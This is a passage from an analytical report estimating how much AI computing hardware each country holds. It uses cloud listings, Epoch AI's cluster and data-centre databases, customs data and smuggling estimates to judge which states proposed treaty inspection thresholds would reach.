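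The OECD also sorts chips more finely. Its top tier contains chips that can train models, including the A100 and H100, as well as Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and AMD's MI300X, three chip lines the 2023 census did not cover. The second tier, which now includes the V100, contains chips that can adjust an existing model but not train one from scratch. The third contains chips that can only run models, and the fourth contains chips of no use for AI. Each zone gets the tier of its best chip, so a zone with one rack of A100s ranks the same as one with ten thousand H100s.

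The new version covers seven companies so far, including China's Baidu, but not yet Huawei, which both earlier studies counted. The OECD's chip list also omits Huawei's Ascend chips. The OECD's figures for China are therefore probably too low, and it advises caution when comparing versions of the data.

### What the public listings leave out

A listing shows that a chip is available in a region, but not how many the cloud provider has there. The experts Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed said that the quantity varies a lot and can be so small that only a few customers can use the chips at once. They generally expected American regions to hold more chips of any given type than regions elsewhere, which would make the real distribution more unequal than the count of regions suggests.

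The 70% figure is the nine companies' share of customer spending on public cloud services, most of which have nothing to do with AI. It does not measure coverage, the share of the world's AI compute that a dataset records. Nobody can calculate coverage from listings that contain no quantities.

Private clusters are probably the largest omission by chip count. In early 2024 Mark Zuckerberg said Meta was investing in 340,000 H100s and A100s, none of which would appear in a census of rented computing. But companies like Meta build mostly in countries already on the list, so including their clusters would probably add few new states.

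Government machines and local cloud firms matter more for the number of states. Finland had no region with AI chips in the 2023 census, yet it hosts LUMI, a European supercomputer with 11,912 AMD GPUs. Even if each GPU ran at a tenth of an H100's speed, LUMI would equal nearly 1,200 H100s, about 75 times the lowest proposed threshold. Russia and Iran are also missing, which shows only that none of the six companies offered AI chips there. According to The Decoder, Cassava Technologies plans five data centres in Africa with support from Nvidia and Google. These would not appear because Cassava is not one of the nine companies.

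University machines are the hardest to judge. The Decoder describes Nicolás Wolovick, a computer scientist in Córdoba, Argentina, who does AI research with outdated chips in a converted classroom. The computing power in a room like that could be above or below a threshold of sixteen H100-equivalents, and it would not appear in any public listing.

Some governments could fill these gaps from their own records. Norway, for example, now requires data-centre operators to register and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads.

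### Is 33 a floor?

Anything the census leaves out could only add states to the list, so a trigger of sixteen H100-equivalents would probably reach at least 33 states (32 without Hong Kong). This holds only if every country on the list has at least one site with more than sixteen H100-equivalents, which is easy to believe for some chips and less so for others.

The assumption is very safe for H100s. Three of the usual eight-chip servers hold 24 chips and draw about 31 kW, a tiny amount for a commercial data centre. A company that offers H100s to the public in a region is very unlikely to install fewer than three servers there.

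Older chips are slower, so it takes more of them to reach the threshold. The table uses Nvidia's published peak speeds for 16-bit numbers. It also includes the memory limit from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, because exceeding either limit is enough.

| Chip | Peak speed | Chips needed to exceed 16 H100s in speed | Eight-chip servers | Chips needed to exceed 1,280 GB of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
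| H100 | 989 TFLOP/s | 17 | 3 | 17 |
| A100 | 312 TFLOP/s | 51 | 7 | 17 or 33, depending on the version |
| V100 | 125 TFLOP/s | 127 | 16 | 41 or 81, depending on the version |

A region with A100s needs seven servers to exceed the speed limit, or three to five to exceed the memory limit. That is a small installation for a company with customers across a country, so the 24 countries with training hardware in the 2025 study are very likely all above the threshold.

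Inspection is less certain for the nine countries with hardware only for running models. Under a rule based on speed alone, a region would need at least 127 V100s to reach the threshold, or 244 chips if it had only slower ones such as Nvidia's T4. Most regions probably have that many, because a cloud company has to serve several customers at once and keep some spare machines. But the experts mentioned regions with very few GPUs, and in a small market the company might have installed only a few dozen. The memory limit would cover some of these regions.

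The location of the chips within a region could also matter. A region usually consists of several data centres, and a hundred V100s split among three buildings might not exceed the limit in any one of them, so a treaty that counted each building separately would miss more of these regions. The draft by Scher and colleagues would probably count the chips together, since cloud companies link a region's data centres with cables much faster than the draft's 25 Gbit/s limit.

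A cautious reading is that the nine companies' regions alone put between 24 and 33 countries and territories above sixteen H100-equivalents, and the true number is probably close to 33. The total for all hardware would be higher, since it would include countries with a supercomputer or a local cloud firm.

The listings help much less with the higher thresholds. A region would need more than 7,900 V100s or about 3,200 A100s to exceed 1,000 H100-equivalents, and the public information would be the same whether or not it had them. Lehdonvirta and colleagues asked their experts for numbers, but none was willing or able to give any. Estimates for the higher thresholds therefore have to start from individual clusters and data centres.

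## Counting clusters, chips and data centres by country

Most public figures on how much AI hardware each country has derive from Epoch AI's data. Epoch keeps separate databases of clusters, large data centres, chip sales, chip owners and chip imports, each with different gaps. Those that give national shares put the United States at roughly three quarters of the world's AI compute. China's share is much less certain, and the evidence on Europe and the Gulf is only suggestive.

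### Clusters that somebody wrote about

In *GPU Clusters*, Pilz, Rahman and colleagues list more than 500 clusters and supercomputers. They searched Google for terms like "AI supercomputer", used the language model GPT-4o to extract machine names from the articles, and added others from public rankings and GPU rental marketplaces. Then they looked up each cluster's chips, location, owner and opening date by hand. They calculate a cluster's performance by multiplying the number of chips by the speed of one chip.

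In May 2025 the United States had about three quarters of the performance on the list, China had 15%, and all other countries together had about 10%. The accompanying paper, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), describes the UK, Germany and Japan, which used to be major supercomputing countries, as marginal. The share held by government machines has also fallen as the private share has grown. El Capitan, the largest known public machine in 2025, had less than a quarter of the performance of Colossus, the cluster built by Elon Musk's company xAI.

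As of March 2025, the list covered only 10–20% of the world's cluster performance. Pilz and colleagues think its breakdown by country is still broadly right, although companies and governments report their hardware very unevenly.

China's computing power is the hardest to count. To protect their sources, Pilz and colleagues publish the Chinese entries without names or links and round the values to one significant figure. A Chinese cluster listed at 10,000 H100-equivalents could have anything from 9,500 to nearly 15,000, and outsiders can't check the figure. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who used the data to study AI investment, treat the Chinese totals as a lower bound. China's 15% share can't be treated the same way, because the list misses most American hardware too.

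### Data centres measured from their cooling

Epoch compiles its database of AI data centres by identifying individual buildings. Its researchers learn of a site from news reports, company announcements or permits, then find it on satellite images. They look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse.

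Epoch AI also estimates a site's power from its cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the team counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model, built from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building stated a water flow that converts to almost exactly the same capacity. Estimates for other sites are less exact, but Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

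Estimating a site's compute from its power requires a guess about its chips. If the company hasn't disclosed them, the researchers assume that it installed whatever it was buying one quarter earlier. This assumption matters a lot because compute per megawatt varies widely between chips. An H100 server draws nearly 1.3 kW per chip, and Epoch adds 14% for other equipment, so a megawatt runs about 690 H100s. The largest site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1,180 H100-equivalents per megawatt because its chips are newer. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 480 per megawatt, based on 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

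On 30 November 2026 the database had 99 sites with a combined 15.7 GW of power for computing equipment. The five largest by compute are all American:

| Site | Owner | Power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
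| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

The United States has the most sites, including 15 in Texas and seven each in Ohio and Virginia, according to Epoch AI's database. Sites elsewhere include Horinger and two in Malaysia run by DayOne. One of the Malaysian sites, Nusajaya in Johor Bahru, ranked fifth in the world by power on 27 November, with 473 MW, but dropped out of the top five within three days. In an earlier edition of the database, from July, China had three of the 60 or so largest sites, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026).

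These site counts are a poor measure of national shares. To get a more balanced map, Epoch accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States, which inflates the foreign count. But local governments in many countries don't publish construction permits, so foreign sites are harder to find.

Epoch estimates that the database covers 46% of the world's working AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. That is about three times the share that Koopmanschap and Barten reported Epoch had traced to particular buildings, so coverage has improved quickly. Some of the missing compute is at sites under 100 MW, which is about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the rule of thumb of 1,000 per megawatt. The database is therefore useful mainly for the highest of the proposed thresholds and provides little information about who would be above the lower ones.

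Epoch also counts buildings up to about 10 km apart as one data centre if they share an owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them. One of these sites could count as several smaller ones under a treaty that counted only networked clusters.

### Chips sold and chips owned

Counting chips at the point of sale avoids having to find the buildings that house them. Most AI chips come from a few companies, and Nvidia, the largest, publishes its revenue every quarter. Epoch AI divides that revenue among Nvidia's chip models, mostly using the company's comments on its earnings, and then divides by estimated prices to get the number of chips. It checks the result against Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation by October 2025.

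By March 2026 this method gave a world total of about 20.2 million H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten describe these as chips, but ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* makes the unit clear when it cites Epoch's total as 20 million.

The total is higher now. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold per quarter doubles every nine months, which is growth of about 26% a quarter. If that growth was steady, customers bought about 4.2 million H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2026, 5.3 million in the second and 6.6 million in the third. Added to the earlier total, these sales bring the stock to about 32 million at the end of September. Allowing a quarter for installation, that is roughly what was running at the start of December.

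The data-centre database gives a similar answer. The five sites in the table have about 1,100 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Most other sites probably have older chips, so 900 to 1,000 per megawatt is a fair guess for all 99, which gives 14 to 16 million H100-equivalents. If that is 46% of the total, the world has 31 to 34 million. The two methods share some of Epoch's sales data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The interval on the 46% alone would allow a world total of about 18 to 52 million.

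Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch's ownership data don't show which country the chips are in. In March 2026 Epoch also could not trace about 4.5 million H100-equivalents to any owner, probably more than all the AI compute in China at the time.

### Chips followed through customs

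In October 2026 Epoch published estimates of where AI chips went. The estimates rely on customs records, because companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*) and nearly every chip therefore crosses a border on its way to the customer. Epoch adds an estimate of the chips that China makes for itself.

Of the AI compute supplied since 2022, 72% ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American share rose from 60–63% a year between 2022 and 2024 to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, from an investment newsletter.

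China's share of chips is 18%, almost twice its share of compute. One reason is the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American export controls. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, which together have the computing power of only 224,000 H100s. ChinaTalk also points out that the H20's fast memory arguably makes it better than the H100 at running finished models, so H100-equivalents understate what these chips can do.

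Customs data can also mislead, because they record what traders declare. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. At $31,000 per H100, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 chips. That is half a per cent of the world's stock in March 2026, so it hardly changes the American share, but it is around 5% of China's stock.

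### All data centres, by building and by megawatt

The oldest kind of ranking simply counts data centres of all sorts. Counts like this often put Germany ahead of China.

That ranking does not reflect where AI chips are, because a building count gives Colossus 2 the same weight as a hall of web servers in Frankfurt, and Germany has many such halls. The counts also probably miss many Chinese sites, so part of Germany's lead may come from who compiles the lists. The research firm SemiAnalysis has mapped more than 1,000 facilities in China, where some of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange and most of the documents are in Chinese (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026, *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*).

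Measuring power fixes some of this. Everlyn and colleagues estimate that at the end of 2026 the United States will have 56 GW of data-centre capacity and China over 24 GW. The rest of Asia and the Pacific has about 15 GW, Europe, the Middle East and Africa together about 14 GW, and Latin America about 2 GW, so China has more capacity than all of Europe, let alone Germany. The United States has half of the world total and China more than a fifth, but these shares understate the US lead in AI computing, because much of the power runs ordinary computing and Chinese AI chips do less with each megawatt.

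The measures line up like this:

| Measure | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, all data centres (Everlyn and colleagues) | end of 2026 | 50% | 22% |
| Number of AI chips (Banyan Hill) | 2022 to mid-2026 | not given | 18% |
| Speed of listed clusters (Pilz and colleagues) | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
| AI compute by destination (Epoch AI) | 2022 to mid-2026 | 72% | about 10% |

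The closer a measure gets to AI compute, the smaller China's share is, while the American share rises from half to almost three quarters.

### Planned sites counted as working ones

Some rankings of countries by AI compute give the United States about 40 million H100-equivalents and the United Arab Emirates about 23 million. Neither can be right. The American figure alone is twice the world total of March 2026 and well above the roughly 32 million that exist now.

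The source of the error is probably Pilz and colleagues' own spreadsheet, which lists planned clusters next to working ones and marks them in a column called "Status". Anyone who adds up the compute column by country without filtering for status gets totals like these. A few of the planned entries are enough to show it:

| Entry | Country | Planned for | Power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
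| Abu Dhabi campus, phase 2 | UAE | 2030 | 5,000 MW | 20 million |
| Stargate UAE, phase 2 | UAE | 2029 | 1,000 MW | 2.5 million |
| Meta $200 billion campus | United States | 2030 | 5,000 MW | 20 million |
| Meta Louisiana | United States | 2030 | 2,260 MW | 5.1 million |
| Stargate Abilene, phase 3 | United States | 2027 | 2,200 MW | 5.1 million |
| Neom, phase 2 | Saudi Arabia | 2031 | 1,500 MW | 5.1 million |
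| South Korean 3 GW cluster | South Korea | 2028 | 3,000 MW | 5.1 million |
| Reliance, Jamnagar | India | 2027 | 1,000 MW | 1.1 million |

The two Emirati entries make up 22.5 million of the 23 million. Twelve planned American entries total about 37 million. More than half of that is the Meta campus, which the spreadsheet describes as a rumour and marks as "Unlikely".

The planned figures are also inflated. Epoch's researchers estimated many of them from the announced power and the year of completion, which means assuming chips that nobody makes yet. This method gives the Abu Dhabi campus 4,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt, more than three times as many as Colossus 2. If it used the same chips as Colossus 2, the campus would hold about 6 million H100-equivalents.

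Some entries also overlap. The 1,000 MW Stargate site in the UAE is part of the 5,000 MW campus, so adding the two entries counts the site twice. The same is true of the phases at Abilene. The spreadsheet has a column that records which entry builds on which, and a careful user would keep only the latest phase that is running.

A milder version of the problem appears in the press. Liang writes that more than 60 very large AI data centres had a combined capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. Together, these figures imply a world total of about 44 million H100-equivalents in July. The sales data imply about 25 million at the end of June, which would put the data centres' share at nearly half.

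The 27% also doesn't match Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page, which gives 44% coverage for 86 sites in September. The 12 million may include capacity still under construction, as Liang's count of sites does, or the 27% may come from an older edition with fewer sites. In either case, dividing 12 million by 27% would not give a reliable world total.

The data-centre database can be misread in the same way. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* listed 96 sites in mid-November, of which 76 were operating and 20 were under construction. A trigger based on possession of chips would not apply to a site without them, whatever its size.

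### How much is in China

ChinaTalk made the most detailed public estimate in April 2026, by adding up every way in which Chinese companies get AI compute:

| Source | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
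| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk article worked backwards from how much compute Chinese models need and reached nearly the same total. ChinaTalk is still confident of the number only to within an order of magnitude.

A count for an inspection treaty has to leave out the last component, rented chips, because these are in Malaysia or elsewhere abroad, and the host state would have to admit the inspectors. That leaves about 1.8 million H100-equivalents on Chinese territory, 9% of the world total at the time, which is close to Epoch's 10%.

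The smuggling figure is the weakest of the three that remain. ChinaTalk simulated many combinations of assumptions and got a median of 240,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China during 2025. The median rose to 312,000 after news broke of an alleged plot by executives at the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. Epoch's estimate is higher, with a median of 660,000 smuggled through 2025 and a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At that median, smuggled chips would be about a third of China's compute.

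Chinese-made chips are easier to count because the companies publish some of their sales. ChinaTalk counts 650,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips as about 499,000 H100-equivalents based on their specifications, but says it is unclear how good the chips and their software are.

A reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 PFLOP/s at the end of 2025 (one PFLOP/s is 10^15 FLOP/s). This figure is hard to use because its H100 equivalent depends on the number format. It equals 1.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit numbers, which is close to ChinaTalk's estimate for Chinese territory, but only 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit numbers.

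The picture has become less clear since April. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from November, uses a new model in which rented chips are about a fifth of China's supply instead of more than a third. It estimates that the rented clusters suitable for training the most advanced models hold roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. If those are most of what Chinese companies rent, the total would be about 6 million, with 4.8 million inside China, or 15% of the present world stock. That is one and a half times the customs-based share. Some of the difference may be real growth, but a jump from 1.8 to 4.8 million in seven months is hard to believe, and much of it probably comes from the change of model.

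According to a Reuters report cited by Crawford (2026) in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, another 600,000 or so Nvidia H200s are in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing has not approved large-scale imports. The H200 is as fast as the H100, so this stockpile would add a third to ChinaTalk's April figure for Chinese territory. The stockpile counts only if a treaty covers chips in storage, as the draft by Scher and colleagues presumably would, whether or not the chips are networked.

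### Shares at the end of 2026

Judging by the customs data, about 18% of the world's AI compute is outside the United States and China. Countries other than these two received perhaps 12% of the new supply in the first half of 2026, if China's share was still about 10%.

There is no comparable source for how this remainder divides up. A rough split in proportion to the power of all data centres would give about 8% to Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 9% to Asia and the Pacific without China, and 1% to Latin America. Europe has most of the data centres in its group but also a lot of ordinary computing, so its share of AI compute is probably somewhat lower than this split implies.

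In the Gulf, removing the two planned entries from the 23 million leaves the UAE with about half a million H100-equivalents, some of which may also be planned. Saudi Arabia's state-backed company Humain announced a first phase of 18,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or at least 45,000 H100-equivalents. The Nusajaya site in Malaysia would hold around 400,000 to 550,000 H100-equivalents if its chips resemble those in the large American data centres. This one industrial park in Johor may therefore have about as much AI compute as the entire Gulf.

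| Region | Share of working AI compute, late 2026 | H100-equivalents | How solid |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 70–78% | 22–25 million | clusters and customs data agree |
| China, with Hong Kong | 9–15% | 3–5 million | depends on smuggling and on the quality of Chinese chips |
| Europe | 4–8% | 1.3–2.6 million | inferred from the remainder |
| Gulf states | 1–3% | 0.3–1 million | inferred, mostly from plans |
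| Everyone else | 5–12% | 1.6–3.8 million | inferred from the remainder |

The H100-equivalent figures assume a world stock of 32 million. If the stock were 25 or 40 million, they would fall or rise by about a quarter, but the shares would stay the same. The ranges are judgements about the evidence, not statistical intervals. Even the upper end for China could be too low if the number of smuggled chips was near the top of Epoch's range and Chinese customers had already taken delivery of the chips held in Hong Kong.

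## Which states possession triggers would reach

Public data on working sites suggest that a rule letting inspectors enter any state with a site above 100,000 H100-equivalents would reach two states, the United States and Malaysia. A threshold of 10,000 would reach at least five states, and a threshold of 1,000 at least 18. A threshold of 16, the lowest anyone has proposed, would reach between 33 and 124 states.

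No treaty is in force, so no treaty body keeps such a list. These numbers combine the cluster list that Pilz and colleagues compiled for Epoch AI with Epoch's database of large data centres and the census of cloud regions. The cluster list covers only 10–20% of the world's cluster performance, and its newest working cluster dates from June 2025, so the counts at every level are minimums.

### How to count

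We compare the largest working site in each country with each trigger level. Pilz and colleagues give every cluster a status and a certainty rating, their judgement of how likely it is to exist in roughly the form they describe.

Only clusters with the status "existing" count here, which excludes announced projects and retired machines such as Summit, an American supercomputer that closed in November 2024. Clusters rated "unlikely" are also excluded, such as a set of 1,024 H100s in India that an industry expert doubts exists. A state that hosts a "confirmed" cluster goes on the firm list, while a state with only "likely" clusters is a plausible addition.

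The list also records whether the chips form a single cluster. This matters most for China, whose largest working entry has about 30,000 H100-equivalents but isn't a single cluster. If a machine grew in phases, only the latest phase counts. Some entries have no country. For example, the cloud company Sesterce planned a cluster of 8,192 H100s for Spain and then moved it to "the Nordics", so it can't count towards any state.

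The data-centre database is more up to date for the largest sites, and it adds two states at levels where the cluster list has no confirmed entry for them. Huawei's site at Horinger, with about 81,000 H100-equivalents, puts China above 10,000. The DayOne site at Nusajaya probably puts Malaysia above 100,000. Epoch AI's summary gives no chip count for that site, but it had 473 MW of power for computing in late November. Even if its chips did no more per megawatt than Huawei's, it would hold about 227,000 H100-equivalents. It would fall below 100,000 only if its chips did less than half as much per megawatt as Huawei's.

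The choice of number format does not move any state across any of the five levels. Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents from each chip's fastest format, usually 8-bit, whereas the five levels here come from 16-bit speeds. The two methods give the same result for Nvidia's recent chips, but not for the AMD chips in the Finnish supercomputer LUMI, which are no faster in 8-bit than in 16-bit. LUMI has 2,300 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's method and 4,600 by 16-bit speed.

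### The largest site in each country

The table gives the largest confirmed site in each state that has at least 1,000 H100-equivalents in one place. The last column gives any larger site that is likely but not confirmed.

| State | Largest confirmed site | Opened | Chips | H100-equivalents | Larger, but only likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Colossus 2, Memphis | – | mixed | 1,475,000 | |
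| Malaysia | DayOne Nusajaya, Johor Bahru | – | unknown | 227,000 or more | |
| China | Huawei Horinger | – | Huawei | 81,000 | |
| Germany | JUPITER, Jülich | June 2025 | 23,536 GH200 | 23,500 | |
| Switzerland | Alps, Lugano | September 2024 | 10,752 GH200 | 10,800 | |
| Japan | ABCI 3.0, Kashiwa | January 2025 | 6,128 H200 | 6,100 | |
| United Kingdom | Isambard-AI, Bristol | June 2025 | 5,448 GH200 | 5,400 | |
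| Spain | MareNostrum 5, Barcelona | November 2023 | 4,480 H100 | 4,500 | |
| Italy | Leonardo, Bologna | November 2022 | 13,824 A100 | 4,400 | |
| India | Yotta NM1, Navi Mumbai | May 2024 | 4,096 H100 | 4,100 | |
| Finland | LUMI, Kajaani | September 2022 | 11,912 AMD MI250X | 2,300 | Nebius, Mäntsälä: 8,000 |
| France | EXA1-HE | April 2024 | 1,908 GH200 | 1,900 | Sesterce, Paris: 4,100 |
| Denmark | Gefion | October 2024 | 1,528 H100 | 1,500 | |
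| United Arab Emirates | Core42 SuperPOD | October 2024 | 1,272 H100 | 1,300 | |
| Israel | Israel-1, first phase | November 2023 | 1,024 H100 | 1,000 | Israel-1, expanded: 2,000 |
| Singapore | Sustainable Metal Cloud | May 2024 | 1,024 H100 | 1,000 | |
| Taiwan | Ubilink, New Taipei | November 2024 | 1,024 H100 | 1,000 | |
| Thailand | GreenNode, Bangkok | June 2024 | 1,024 H100 | 1,000 | |
| South Korea | NHN Cloud, Gwangju | November 2023 | about 1,000 H100 | 1,000 | |
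| Norway | none | | | | NexGen, Hønefoss: 16,400 |
| Saudi Arabia | none | | | | Aramco and Groq, Dammam: 7,500 |
| Sweden | none | | | | unnamed owner: 4,000 |
| Canada | none | | | | unnamed owner, Quebec: 2,000 |

GH200 is an Nvidia product that combines an ordinary processor with a graphics chip that is about as fast as an H100. Epoch AI lists Denmark's Gefion at 3,000 H100-equivalents, although it contains 1,528 H100s. The higher figure probably comes from the owner's announced speed, so the table uses the chip count.

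In eight of these states, the confirmed machine is a publicly funded supercomputer: Germany, Switzerland, Japan, the United Kingdom, Spain, Italy, Finland and France. Governments and universities announce their machines and enter them in public rankings, while companies often don't disclose theirs. Germany and Switzerland are on the list at the 10,000 threshold only because of computers built for scientists. The French machine belongs to the military division of France's atomic energy commission, though France also has a civilian research machine, Jean Zay, with about 1,600 H100-equivalents.

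The evidence for the "likely" entries is weaker. For Norway, NexGen advertised "up to" 16,384 H100s in a single cluster, but a company can advertise a maximum before it has bought the chips. The Swedish and Canadian entries come from private correspondence with Epoch AI about clusters for rent.

### The states at each level

| Level | Confirmed above it | Plausible further states | Reason for doubt |
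|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2: United States, Malaysia | China, United Arab Emirates, United Kingdom, France | China's largest known site is slightly too small. The other three have projects due in 2026 that may be late or smaller than announced. |
| 10,000 | 5: the two above, China, Germany, Switzerland | Norway, Finland, United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, Taiwan, Italy, France, United Kingdom | Norway's cluster may be advertised capacity. The other eight have projects due by the end of 2026. |
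| 1,000 | 18: the five above, Japan, United Kingdom, Spain, Italy, India, Finland, France, Denmark, United Arab Emirates, Israel, Singapore, Taiwan, Thailand | South Korea, Norway, Saudi Arabia, Sweden, Canada, Australia, Ireland, Netherlands, Vietnam | South Korea is exactly on the line. Four states have only "likely" clusters. The rest have cloud regions of unknown size or a planned cluster. |
| 100 | 19: the 18 above, South Korea | Norway, Saudi Arabia, Sweden, Canada, Australia, Ireland, Netherlands, Vietnam and probably others | Owners rarely announce clusters this small, and cloud companies don't publish chip numbers. |
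| 16 | 24: the 19 above, Australia, Canada, Ireland, Netherlands, Sweden | Norway, Saudi Arabia, Vietnam, Indonesia, Brazil, Mexico, South Africa, Turkey, Argentina, Chile, Peru and many others | Three ordinary servers are enough, and nobody counts them. |

A threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents would very probably reach China as well. Horinger would cross the threshold if it were 1.24 times its estimated size, which is within Epoch's usual margin of error. China also has an estimated 3 to 5 million H100-equivalents on its territory, which Chinese operators would have to spread over at least 30 sites to keep every site at or below 100,000.

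The British and French candidates at that level are much less certain. Nscale, a British cloud company, plans a site in Loughton, near London, that could house 45,000 Blackwell chips, or about 114,000 H100-equivalents, if it draws the full 90 MW it could eventually support. Without expansion, the site can support 50 MW, enough for only about 52,000 H100-equivalents. Sesterce's planned site in Valence would have 40,000 chips, which would be about 101,000 H100-equivalents if they are Blackwells but far below that level if they are an older chip.

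At a threshold of 10,000, the plausible additions are based on firmer plans. These include an expansion to 60,000 H100s at Nebius's Finnish site, due in the second half of 2025, and 16,384 H100s at Yotta's site in India, due in 2025. Foxconn plans 4,608 Blackwell chips in Taiwan (about 12,000 H100-equivalents), and the Italian company iGenius plans 5,760 (about 15,000). Projects like these often run late, but if half of the nine candidates now have a working site, the threshold would reach nine or ten states, which is probably closer to the truth than five.

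Australia, Ireland and the Netherlands are in the 1,000 row because cloud companies offered A100s or H100s there in 2023, though the number is not public. The technology company FPT announced a centre in Vietnam with "thousands" of H100s, due to open in January 2025.

### One rack is enough at the lowest level

The size of a country's AI industry hardly affects whether a trigger of 16 H100-equivalents would reach it. A single Nvidia GB200 NVL72 cabinet has about 180 H100-equivalents, which is above both that trigger and the next one, 100. A hospital group, bank or telephone company could buy one without appearing on any list of AI clusters.

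A university cluster would also exceed the threshold. TSUBAME4.0, at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, has 240 servers with four H100s each, and any five of them would be enough. A department with far less money could exceed it with three eight-chip H100 servers. At about $31,000 per H100, the 24 chips would cost roughly $750,000, which one large research grant could cover.

The lower end of the range is the 33 countries and territories where Hawkins and colleagues found AI chips for rent in the public cloud. The 24 states in the table's second column are those that can be named because there is evidence of individual clusters or training-grade cloud chips there.

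The upper end is 124 countries, which counts the United States and the 123 others where Richardson and colleagues found an existing or planned data-centre project. Many of those data centres probably have no AI chips, and some don't exist yet. But 124 is not a strict ceiling, because a university can keep three servers in a converted classroom without a data centre.

Comparing two of the lists gives a rough idea of how many states both miss. Of the 23 states in the table of largest sites, 18 were also among the 29 where the 2023 census found AI chips in the cloud, counting Hong Kong as part of China. The other five were Denmark, Finland, Norway, Spain and the United Arab Emirates. If the two lists missed states independently of each other, the total number of states with AI chips would be about 29 × 23 ÷ 18, or 37. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way from two rounds of trapping.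 But both lists favour rich countries with large markets, so a poor country missing from one is likely to be missing from the other too. So the total is probably well above 37, though public data don't show by how much.

### The United Arab Emirates, from 1,272 chips to a possible 250,000

The UAE is the hardest state to place because its plans are much bigger than its confirmed hardware. In October 2023 its public cloud regions had no AI chips. A year later Core42, part of the Emirati technology group G42, had a working cluster of 1,272 H100s. The cluster needs about 1.8 MW and exceeds the 1,000 level by about a quarter. It is the only confirmed Emirati cluster of that size.

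The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported after private conversations with executives at Microsoft and G42 that three larger sites were being prepared for Microsoft. Two would have 30 MW and about 15,000 H100s each. The other would have 100 MW and 50,000 to 60,000 H100s, and was due in the third quarter of 2025, probably in Ajman. Any one of the three would take the UAE above 10,000 but not above 100,000.

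That leaves the first phase of Stargate UAE, a project in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI, with 200 MW expected in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the site will have 100,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, equal to about 250,000 H100s, but also calculates that this many chips would need about 350 MW. At 200 MW, the site could run only about 57,000 chips, equal to about 143,000 H100s, which would still put the UAE above the highest level.

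The confirmed evidence puts the UAE above 1,000 H100-equivalents. It is probably above 10,000 by now, because it would be below that only if three separate projects and Stargate were all late or cancelled. Whether it is above 100,000 depends on whether one 200 MW site has opened on time, which satellite images could show fairly easily.

### Switzerland, 752 chips above the line

Switzerland's hardware is well documented but close to a threshold. In 2023 the best chips in its public cloud were V100s, which placed it in the "Compute South". In June 2024 the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in Lugano had 6,400 GH200 chips running in its new Alps machine. By 17 September it had 10,752, which took Switzerland past 10,000.

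Alps has only 7.5% more computing power than the threshold. The underlying proposal, by Miotti and colleagues, sets the limit at 10^19 FLOP/s, which Alps exceeds by 6%, reaching about 1.06 × 10^19 using 16-bit numbers. If the centre moved 752 chips to another site, a rule that applied only above 10,000 chips would no longer reach Switzerland.

Epoch AI also notes that Alps is spread over several places and that it is unclear which parts are where, although the GH200s are by far the largest part. Whether a treaty reached Switzerland could therefore depend on whether it counted only chips in one building or everything on the same network, even though the operator has published the number of chips.

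At a threshold of 1,000, no such argument would help Switzerland, because Alps is more than ten times that size. To reach a threshold of 100,000, Switzerland would need more than nine times its present hardware in one place.

### Counting a country's total

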